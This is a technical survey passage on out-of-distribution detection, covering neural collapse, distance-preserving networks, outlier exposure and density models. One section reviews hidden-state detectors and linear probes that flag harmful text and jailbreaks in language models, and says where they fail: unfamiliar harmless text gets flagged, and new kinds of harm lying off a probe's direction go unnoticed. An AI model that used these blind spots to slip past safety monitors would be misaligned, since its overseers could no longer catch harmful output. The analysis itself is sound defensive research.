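Fine-tuning made the nearest-neighbour score better at finding new classes but much worse at rejecting unrelated images, including handwritten digits. Still, 25.4% is far below the chance level of 95%, so the fine-tuned features kept a good deal of information about the kind of image.

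The method in the last row first uses the pretrained features to reject images of the wrong kind, then uses the fine-tuned features to look for new classes. The first stage's threshold is set so that 99% of the training images pass. This worked poorly on a dataset of rocks, where outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop pushed the threshold too high. With a fine-tuned ResNet-50 for the second stage, the detector accepted 52.5% of unrelated images on that dataset. Lowering the pass rate to 98% reduced this to 27.9%.

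### Neural collapse

Training on class labels can also remove most of the variation within each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho called this pattern neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). It appears when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on the training set. The features of each class move towards the class mean, and the means spread out until they are equally far apart. Each class's weight vector lines up with its mean, so the network in effect assigns every input to the class with the nearest mean.

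The means of K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions. In a ten-class network with 2,048 hidden features, complete collapse would confine the training features to nine dimensions. The other dimensions would be useless for classification, but an airplane might differ from a cat in them.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how close networks come to this. Their measure is the effective rank,

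exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

where λ_i is the share of the features' variance in the i-th direction. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 99% and 1% give 1.06. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank of a network with 2,048 features was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. On the rock dataset it was about 62 times the number of classes, which the team attributes to the variety of images within each class.

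When collapse leaves normal inputs with almost no variation in some direction, even a small deviation there can add a lot to a Mahalanobis score. But developers usually add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which limits this effect. For example, a deviation of 0.05 in a direction with variance 0.0001 adds 25 to the score without the constant, but about 0.25 with a constant of 0.01. The small variance also doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs that don't deviate in that direction.

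The team proves that distance and output scores cannot separate normal from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs well if the features of both have small components outside the class directions and similar components along them. That condition holds only partly in practice. In 38 of 40 tests, OOD images had larger components outside the class directions than normal images did, which left some signal for telling the two apart.

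To prevent collapse, they train the network both to classify images and to predict DINOv2's features after removing the directions that distinguish the classes. With a ResNet-50, this reduced the FPR@95 on unrelated images by 11.6 percentage points for the Mahalanobis score and 12.9 for nearest neighbours, without lowering accuracy. Fine-tuning DINOv2 with cross-entropy alone did not prevent collapse, since the effective rank fell during training.

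Studies disagree about whether collapse helps OOD detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse detected OOD images better (a correlation of 0.77), although their features were less useful for learning new classes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a loss term that pulls features towards their class centres harms detection. Harun and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Haas and others as evidence that collapse improves detection, while Yang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of harm.

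The disagreement probably comes from where the network maps unfamiliar inputs. Tight clusters leave more empty space, which helps only if unfamiliar inputs are mapped there rather than into the clusters. The network is more likely to map them into the clusters when all the training images are of one kind. Comparing layers also cannot isolate the effect of collapse, because later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways.

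*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a further weakness of explanations based on complete collapse: features can collapse on training data but not on test data. A covariance matrix estimated from training features would then understate how much ordinary new inputs vary, and the Mahalanobis score would raise too many false alarms.

Collapse is less of a problem for a score that uses the input directly. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz (2026), in *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection*, compared two scores for an autoencoder, the distance from an input's compressed code to the nearest cluster centre and the reconstruction error. In some runs the code became nearly constant, so the distance was about the same for every input. The reconstruction error still varied, because it is the difference between the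 output and the input. Reconstruction error was the better score on two of three computer-intrusion datasets, and distance was better on the third.

### Networks that preserve distances

Another approach is to prevent feature collapse when designing the network. A bi-Lipschitz network f satisfies

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

for all pairs of inputs, with fixed positive constants K_L and K_U. The lower bound prevents the network from mapping distant inputs to the same features. The upper bound keeps small changes to an input from having large effects.

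A common way to build such a network is to use residual layers, which compute x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most L, where L is less than 1, then the distance between two outputs of the layer is between 1 − L and 1 + L times the distance between the inputs. With L = 0.9, two inputs 10 apart end up between 1 and 19 apart. Spectral normalisation limits L by rescaling the weights in g.

van Amersfoort and colleagues combined such features with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. One version had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. Another rose from 0.876 to 0.958. But the constrained and unconstrained versions used different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

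Later results suggest a smaller benefit. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) compared several methods on the same architecture, a Wide ResNet. Two earlier methods, DUQ and SNGP, pair distance-preserving features with a special output layer. Their own method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian distribution per class to its features and uses the density as the score. The table gives AUROC percentages for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

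| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Entropy of five networks | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU improves on the ordinary network by two to three and a half points and roughly matches an ensemble while running only one network. DUQ does worse than the ordinary network on all three tests, so preserving distances is not enough by itself. DDU changes both the features and the score, so we can't credit its gain to the constraint alone.

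The guarantee is also weaker in practice. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most researchers allow L to exceed 1 because this works better, but the lower bound then no longer follows. Image networks also reduce the resolution in later layers. The paper proves that under mild conditions, their residual layers preserve distances between low-pass-filtered inputs, which are roughly blurred versions of the images. Two images that differ only in fine detail may therefore get the same features.

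Preserving pixel distance is also questionable. A photograph of a cat shifted a few pixels to the left can be further from the original than a photograph of a different animal in the same pose. A useful classifier has to give the two cat photographs similar features, and the lower bound limits how similar those features can be.

### Overlapping features and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues distinguished two reasons why feature scores fail. The features of normal and OOD inputs may overlap, or they may differ only in directions that the score isn't designed to emphasise.

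To show the first, they trained a network to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. Because the network was not trained to distinguish cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues then asked how well any feature score could do. For four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, they trained a linear classifier, the oracle, on the features of both normal and OOD images and tested it on new images from the same sources. A real detector has no such OOD examples to train on. The oracle still made errors on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate some features that a linear one cannot. But the errors show that much of the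 difference between normal and OOD features is hard to extract, even with labels.

The second problem can be severe when there are many features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features with variance 1, and OOD inputs differ from normal ones only in that their first feature is higher by 4. A Mahalanobis score based on that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.995. The score based on all 100 features has an AUROC of about 0.77, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the difference.

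Li and colleagues measured this effect by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to normal and OOD features together. Keeping only the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, chosen with the help of OOD data, raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the choice did not transfer between OOD datasets. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

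Two existing methods are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data. On vision transformers, a newer type of image network, they performed about as well as the plain Mahalanobis score, or worse.

Modelling the normal features more accurately does not solve the problem either. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to modelling each class as a Gaussian distribution. When Li and colleagues moved the covariance matrix towards one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted the normal features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. The most accurate model gives the most weight to directions in which normal features vary least, but out-of-distribution inputs may not differ from them in those directions.

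Larger models with more pretraining learn more features, which should reduce both problems. In tests of 12 models, both did shrink, but slowly. The largest model, a version of DINOv2, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, as measured by the oracle. The best available detector did worse than the oracle at every scale, and using OOD data to choose directions closed much of the gap. Pretraining therefore provides useful features but doesn't identify which ones will matter for the next unfamiliar input.

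### Hidden states of language models

A language model produces a vector of features, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. Researchers apply the same distance scores to these vectors, but they must first reduce each text to a single vector. A simple way is to average the hidden states of its tokens.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how averaging token features can hide the difference between normal and unfamiliar texts. Normal texts have two tokens, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have two tokens with features near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The features average to about (0, 0) in both kinds of text, so no distance between averages can separate them, even though the individual tokens are easy to tell apart.

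Their method learns several weighted averages, each emphasising different tokens. They tested it on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles, using other kinds of text as OOD inputs. The average FPR@95 was 39.7% for the Mahalanobis score with simple averaging, 60.6% for nearest neighbours and 4.7% for their method. The difference was largest on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, of which the Mahalanobis score accepted 92% and their method 13%. The gain was much smaller for a translation model, where the best earlier method accepted 77.1% of OOD texts and theirs 70.4%.

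Better features do not guarantee that a distance score will rank inputs correctly. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine numbers per text to summarise how a small language model's hidden states change from layer to layer. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the same nine numbers, with ordinary tweets as the reference, had an AUROC of 0.444, which means it tended to rate hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones.

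The explanation is that a group's average squared distance from the reference has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

The hateful tweets were centred further from the reference but were more tightly grouped. Suppose a single feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for normal texts, and one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 for hateful texts. The average squared distance from 0 is 1 for normal texts but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for hateful ones. A classifier that uses the feature itself has an AUROC of 0.67, while one that uses its distance from 0 has about 0.41.

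Reversing the score would help in this case, but a developer would need labelled examples to know that. For spam and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), distance ranked the texts in the right order. Saghir also adjusted the features so that both groups had the same spread. This raised the AUROC for hate speech from 0.444 to 0.545 but lowered it for spam from 0.742 to 0.636. The reversal appeared again in new tests on toxic comments and ironic tweets, but not clearly in ten other evaluations.

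Some apparent successes also came from text length. On the spam data, another score had an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only texts of similar length.

### Distances within clusters of safe data

Harmless requests to a language model cover many subjects, so a single centre may describe them poorly. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compare each text with similar safe texts instead. Their detector needs no unsafe examples and works in four steps:

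1. A sparse autoencoder converts the hidden state into a much longer vector in which most entries are zero. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for a recognisable concept. A typical conversion goes from about 4,000 entries to 16,000, of which around 100 are active.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the safe texts.
3. The detector keeps only the entries that are most often active in safe texts.
4. The anomaly score is the sum of the absolute differences between a new text's entries and those of the nearest cluster centre.

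A second version learns which entries to keep in each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The next table gives averages over five language models with at least 8 billion parameters. The unsafe data were harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks.

| Method | Uses unsafe examples? | AUROC | Unsafe texts caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |
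| Clusters, learned entries | No | 0.909 | 62% |
| Clusters, most active entries | No | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | No | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis | No | 0.893 | 48% |
| Deep SVDD | No | 0.491 | 6% |

The two cluster methods have only slightly higher AUROCs than the Gaussian mixture and Mahalanobis scores. Chen and colleagues argue that the important structure is local, with different entries mattering in different clusters. But when they selected the most active entries separately for each cluster, the AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. The results suggest that hidden states contain useful information about unsafe text, but they are weaker evidence that the cluster methods are needed to use it.

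A larger problem is that the score measures unfamiliarity, not harm. When the test also included harmless text from two sources absent from the safe data, the AUROC of the simpler cluster method fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model, because the detector flagged harmless but unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the score in each cluster with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which raised the AUROC to at least 0.96. The correction used examples from the same sources as the test, so it does not show how the detector would handle other unfamiliar sources.

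### Probes for harmful text

The linear probe in the table is a classifier trained on the hidden states of harmful and harmless texts. For a hidden state h, it estimates

p(harmful | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training determines the weights w and the constant b. It catches far more unsafe texts than the distance scores, but it has the same gap as a classifier for cats and dogs, because its loss places no requirement on hidden states unlike its training data.

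Suppose hidden states have two features, with known harmful texts near (3, 0), known harmless texts near (−3, 0), and a probe that uses only the first feature. A new kind of harmful text at (−3, 8) gets the same score as an ordinary harmless one. The probe's score stays the same however far the hidden state moves perpendicular to the probe's weight vector. A score based on distance from the known texts would flag the new text, but it would also flag a harmless text in the same place.

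The label "harmful", like "anomalous", covers only the examples that the developer collected. Saghir's labelled classifier, trained on hate speech and toxic conversations, had an AUROC of 0.644 on new hate-speech examples from the same source, but only 0.555 on toxic comments from a different source, with a confidence interval that included chance.

That result comes from nine hand-designed features and a small model, and a probe on full hidden states could transfer better. If a language model represents many kinds of harm along one shared direction, a probe trained on some of them would also detect others. The probe's score of 0.986 in Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether this happens, because they gave it labelled unsafe examples and treated it as an upper limit for the other methods. A more direct test would leave out whole categories of harm during training and report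 the probe's results on each one.

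## Training with examples of outliers

Detectors that learn from known anomalies or harmful texts can miss anything unlike those examples. A broader approach is to train on outliers meant to represent unfamiliar inputs in general, such as random photographs that show none of the known classes. Its success depends on how well those outliers represent the unfamiliar inputs the detector later receives.

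### What the ideal detector computes

Suppose a fraction π of future inputs comes from another distribution, with density p(x|OOD), and the rest come from the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is out of distribution is

p(OOD|x) = π · p(x|OOD) / (π · p(x|OOD) + (1 − π) · p(x))

This probability rises with the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), so the ideal detector ranks inputs by that ratio, whatever the value of π. Li and colleagues point out that a model of the training data gives only the denominator, so we wouldn't know the ratio even if we knew p(x) perfectly.

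In the two-class example, with bell curves around −2 and +2, the ideal detector can make opposite decisions about the same input depending on how OOD inputs are distributed, even though p(x) stays the same. If OOD inputs are spread evenly between −12 and 12, their density is 1/24. The ratio of OOD density to p(x) is then 0.77 at x = 0 and about 16 trillion at x = 10, so the ideal detector flags x = 10 before x = 0. If the OOD inputs are instead a new class centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio is about 25 at x = 0 and practically zero at x = 10, so the ideal detector accepts x = 10.

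Li and colleagues give a milder case, in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centered on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of OOD density to normal density is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x. An input of −3 is rare but almost certainly normal, because OOD inputs are even rarer there. Ranking by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, while ranking by low density gives 0.86.

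Using low density as the score amounts to assuming that p(x|OOD) is the same everywhere. Whether this is true depends on how the inputs are measured. If OOD inputs are evenly spread over brightness values, they will no longer be evenly spread when a developer records the logarithm of brightness instead. The ratio of the in-distribution and OOD densities stays the same, because a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor at each input.

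### Classification against a reference distribution

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, turn an assumption about p(x|OOD) into a training procedure. The developer chooses a reference distribution, draws artificial examples from it, and trains a classifier to separate them from the normal data. Let h(x) be the density of the normal data divided by the density of the reference distribution, and let s be the share of training examples that are normal. The correct probability of "normal" is

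P(normal|x) = s · h(x) / (s · h(x) + 1 − s)

This is above ½ exactly where h(x) is above (1 − s)/s. If the reference is uniform, h(x) is proportional to p(x), so the classifier's boundary encloses a level set of the input density.

In the two-class example, suitable reference examples can be drawn uniformly from [−12, 12], in equal number to the normal examples. A classifier that separates normal from reference examples then gives "normal" a probability of 0.83 at x = 2, 0.56 at x = 0 and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ at x = 10. It therefore rejects x = 10, where the classifier that separated the two known classes was most certain.

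The loss is still cross-entropy, but the second class now covers the space. Of 1,000 reference examples, about 83 fall between 9 and 11, where normal inputs practically never occur, so the loss constrains the output there. Beyond 12 there are no examples of either kind, so the output again depends on the form of the classifier.

The ratio of reference examples to normal ones sets the density threshold. With equal numbers, the threshold is 0.042, and the density exceeds it on a single interval from about −3.8 to 3.8. With 2.4 reference examples for every normal one, the threshold rises to 0.1, and the classifier should recover the two clusters that Rigollet's definition gives at that level.

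This approach can also be used to compare detectors without labelled anomalies. With equal weights, the classification error is the average of the share of normal inputs that the detector rejects and the share of reference inputs that it accepts. For the detector that accepts inputs between −3.8 and 3.8, these shares are about 4% and 31%, so the error is about 18%. The detector based on the largest class probability rejects only inputs between −0.43 and 0.43. Its shares are 5% and 96%, so its error is about 51%.

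Steinwart and colleagues prove that a suitably tuned support vector machine trained this way approaches the correct level set as the amount of data grows. They tested it on 16 months of a computer's outgoing network traffic, with each hour summarised by 12 numbers. At nearly every threshold, it had a much lower error than a one-class SVM or a single Gaussian, and about the same error as a mixture of Gaussians. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) applies the same approach to neural networks.

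A detector with a low error against the reference distribution may still miss real intrusions. Steinwart and colleagues warn that its error on real intrusions can be very different, because the developer has to guess how intrusions are distributed.

### Why uniform noise fails for photographs

Reference examples drawn uniformly at random become useless when each input has many measurements. Suppose the normal data occupy half the range of each measurement. With 12 measurements, one reference example in 4,096 falls inside the normal region. A small colour photograph has 3,072 measurements, so the chance that a reference example falls inside the region is below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. Every reference image looks like static, and a network can separate static from photographs of cats without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs.

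Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the true density ranks inputs in the same order as the best possible classifier for telling normal data from uniform noise. They suggest this is why density is a poor anomaly score for photographs. But the proof applies only to the best possible classifier. A real network reaches a loss near zero long before it has learned the density, because none of the noise examples it trains on resemble photographs.

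### Outlier exposure and the extra class

Hendrycks and colleagues used real data as outliers when they introduced outlier exposure. Their classifier still has one output per known class, but training also pushes its predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities. If q(k|x) is the predicted probability of class k, the loss is

average over labelled inputs of [−ln q(y|x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k ln q(k|x)]

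With two classes, an outlier adds 2.31 to the second average if the predicted probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 if they are both 0.5. After training, low confidence is used as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

For the CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers came from a collection of 80 million small images from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. Training with these outliers raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. For a film review classifier, training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised the average from 61.6% to 89.3%. The test outliers came from other datasets and could look quite different from the training outliers. For example, training a house number classifier with everyday photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis.

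The other common design gives the outliers a class of their own, K + 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the best possible outputs for both designs. For outlier exposure, with λ equal to the ratio of outliers to normal inputs, the best output for a known class y is

q(y|x) = P(normal|x) · p(y|x) + (1 − P(normal|x)) / K

With an extra class, it is only the first term, and the extra class has probability 1 − P(normal|x). The next table shows the values these formulas give for the two-class example when the outliers are uniformly distributed on [−12, 12].

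| x | Outlier exposure: largest class probability | Extra class: probability of "outlier" | Extra class: largest known-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A classifier trained with outlier exposure gives almost the same output at x = 0 and x = 10, so low confidence can still mean uncertainty about the class or about whether the input is in distribution. Adding an extra class for outliers separates these two kinds of uncertainty.

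Cross-entropy doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, so outliers can also be used to determine that amount. In one version of their energy score, Liu and colleagues add a loss term during training that makes the energy low on normal inputs and high on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that at the optimum, the energy ranks inputs by P(normal|x) and the class probabilities stay correct.

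### Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the normal data

To compare the designs, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks using the same architecture and the same outliers, photographs from the OpenImages collection. The next table gives each detector's FPR@95.

| Normal data | OOD images | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Extra class: "outlier" score | Extra class: known-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
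| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 63.7% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 80.8% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5% | 47.4% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 93.9% | 84.5% |

All the outlier-trained detectors were nearly perfect on new images from the same source as their training outliers, and they improved greatly on house numbers. But when CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 supplied the unfamiliar images, all of them did worse than the ordinary classifier. The two CIFAR datasets are subsets of the same image collection, so a CIFAR-10 image probably looks more like the normal data than like OpenImages.

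The probability of the extra class was the best score for detecting images from OpenImages, the source of the training outliers, and the worst for images from the other CIFAR dataset. It estimates the ideal ratio with OpenImages as p(x|OOD). The largest known-class probability depends less on the choice of p(x|OOD) because it also uses the classifier's uncertainty about the label. This may explain why Hendrycks and colleagues found an extra class less effective than outlier exposure, while Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference on average once they used the known-class score.

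Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a network with two outputs, one for the class and one for membership, that share features. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR@95 of the class output alone fell from 53.0% to 29.3%, although its loss never used outliers. The membership task had evidently changed the shared features. On CIFAR-100, the class output barely improved.

This design suits semi-supervised learning well because the membership output can train on normal inputs without class labels. When only 10% of the normal data had labels, the design worked better than outlier exposure.

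### The 64-image result

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues tested how many outliers a classifier needs in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021). Each run treated one of 30 ImageNet classes as normal and the other 29 as anomalies. The training outliers came from a larger version of ImageNet without any of the test classes. With all these outliers, an ordinary two-class classifier averaged an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 85.7% for the best earlier method in their comparison. It beat that method with just 64 random outlier images.

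The exact number of outlier images needed depends on the competing method. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that the classifier needed about 256 to beat a newer method that scored 91.6% without any.

Both papers also tested a hypersphere classifier, which uses the same network φ and the same data but calculates the probability of "normal" as

exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)

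The hypersphere classifier treats an input as normal only if its features are close to zero. An ordinary classifier divides the feature space in two, so the normal side extends without limit. Comparing the two is a cleaner test of the loss than the 2019 experiment, in which only Deep SAD had pretraining. The hypersphere classifier did better with very few outliers, but the ordinary classifier overtook it at about 8 outlier images on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet.

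Ruff and colleagues attribute the value of each outlier image to its structure at several scales. A photograph contains fine textures, edges and larger shapes, so a single outlier provides many examples of features that the normal class lacks. To test this, they blurred the outliers to remove fine detail, and the AUROC fell quickly with even slight blurring. That fits the explanation, but blurring also lets the classifier separate the outliers from the normal images in training by sharpness alone. This doesn't help on test images, which are all sharp, so the experiment can't establish how much of the fall is due to the missing detail.

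### What this means for the 2019 argument

The same group had argued in 2019 that a classifier learns to detect only anomalies similar to those in its training data. The later results contradict this for everyday photographs. Even outliers from a single class can be enough. A classifier trained to separate cars from beavers was competitive as a general detector of images that are not cars. A few anomalies can be informative even when anomalies don't resemble one another, because the network can learn features of the normal class that most other images lack.

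But the argument still applies to other kinds of data. The next table lists the average AUROCs that Liznerski and colleagues got with large sets of outliers, alongside those of Deep SVDD, which uses none.

| Normal data | Deep SVDD | Hypersphere classifier | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 61.1% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Bird species | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
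| Textures | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| MNIST | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Outliers hardly helped on the two simplest datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On these datasets, the ordinary classifier also needed many outliers to perform well, while the hypersphere classifier was competitive with a single outlier.

Random photographs were least useful for factory inspection. On a set of manufactured objects with small defects, the hypersphere classifier scored about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while a method based on pretrained features scored about 99%. A scratched screw looks much more like a perfect screw than like a truck, so a classifier that has learned to separate screws from random photographs tends to accept the scratched screw as normal.

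Liznerski and colleagues found that detectors needed more outliers when all classes but one were treated as normal than when only one class was.

### Choosing outliers

A varied set of outliers is usually better than a large set of similar ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the average precision was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, but only to 85.3% with 50. In other tests, 50,000 images from the collection of 80 million worked almost as well as the much larger sample they normally used.

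Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with only cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They conclude that an extra class works only if the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers. This is too strong as a general rule, given the improvements on house numbers and emojis, but it describes the difficult cases well. Li and colleagues also doubt that a developer can choose representative outliers for a task such as driving, where each unfamiliar situation may be different.

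It is less clear whether outliers should resemble the normal data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that making outlier texts more like the normal ones helped, because otherwise the network could rely on superficial differences. In another test, they gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise.

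Liznerski and colleagues studied training with a single outlier image, searching for the images that gave the highest and lowest test AUROC. With the best image for each class, the hypersphere classifier averaged 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes and the ordinary classifier averaged 75.5%. With the worst images, the ordinary classifier fell to 26.3%, far below chance. Images with colours similar to the normal class were often among the worst, so outliers close to the normal data may help only when there are many of them. A developer could not repeat this search because it used the test anomalies.

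Synthetic outliers would remove the need to collect real ones, but early attempts did worse than real images. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. They also tested a GAN trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary, a narrower aim than filling the gaps between clusters. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 88.1% without outliers, 89.6% with the GAN's images and 97.2% with real ones. These results are from 2018 and used a type of GAN that could not reliably produce larger images, so they are weak evidence about what current image generators could do.

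Artificial outliers can work better when a developer knows roughly what the anomalies will look like. Several of the best methods for factory inspection train on artificial defects. Lau and colleagues also found uniform artificial anomalies helpful, but used them alongside real ones.

Pretraining can make outlier examples almost unnecessary for everyday photographs. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to compare each image with two descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of something". Without further training, this gave an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10, and training with outliers raised it to 99.6%. On handwritten digits, training with outliers raised the AUROC from 59.0% to 96.0%. The second description takes the place of the outliers, and what it covers depends on CLIP's training data, which probably included many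 images like the test anomalies.

### The cost under covariate shift

Training a classifier to be uncertain about outliers can make it less accurate on unusual images of the known classes. Li and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure. They tested both on photographs of the same classes from other datasets and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these tests by over 10%. It improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits.

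The best possible outputs for outlier exposure would not cause this loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula adds the same amount, (1 − P(normal|x))/K, for every known class, so the most likely class stays the same. But the differences between classes can become very small. Suppose there are ten classes, a foggy photograph of a cat has a P(normal|x) of 0.02, and "cat" would otherwise have a probability of 0.9. With outlier exposure, "cat" gets 0.116 and each other class gets about 0.098, so a small error in the network's outputs can change the answer.

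Li and colleagues also found a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. That loss is avoidable, since Bitterwolf and colleagues' network was 95.1% accurate with outlier exposure and 95.2% without. However, the two teams used different networks and outliers, and Bitterwolf and colleagues did not report accuracy on corrupted images. A developer who expects fog or a new camera would need to measure accuracy under those conditions as well as the detector's AUROC. Adding a class for outliers doesn't remove the conflict, because the network may assign a photo of a cat in fog to that class if it resembles the outliers.

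## Modelling the density of normal inputs

Training with outliers requires guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. A density model seems to avoid this, because it estimates the input density p(x) from normal data alone. The detector flags every input whose estimated density is below a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace this approach to Bishop and note that a common threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs.

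The density contains the information that class probabilities leave out. In the two-class example, with bell curves around −2 and +2, the 95% threshold is a density of 0.052. The detector accepts everything between about −3.64 and 3.64 and rejects x = 10, where the classifier was most certain. For a new class centred at 10, the AUROC is almost 1 using the density and almost 0 using the largest class probability. For a new class centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the density gives an AUROC of 0.91. But at the 95% threshold the detector accepts almost all of that class, because the density between the two peaks never falls below 0.054.

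### Higher density for the wrong images

These figures assume that p(x) is known exactly. For photographs, a model has to estimate it, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such estimates can identify unfamiliar images. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector f(x) of the same length, and training fits these vectors to a simple distribution, usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. The density of an image is then

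ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_z is the simple distribution and the second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Ruff and colleagues count it as an advantage of flows that this calculation needs no approximation.

The next table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher density.

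| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.83 |

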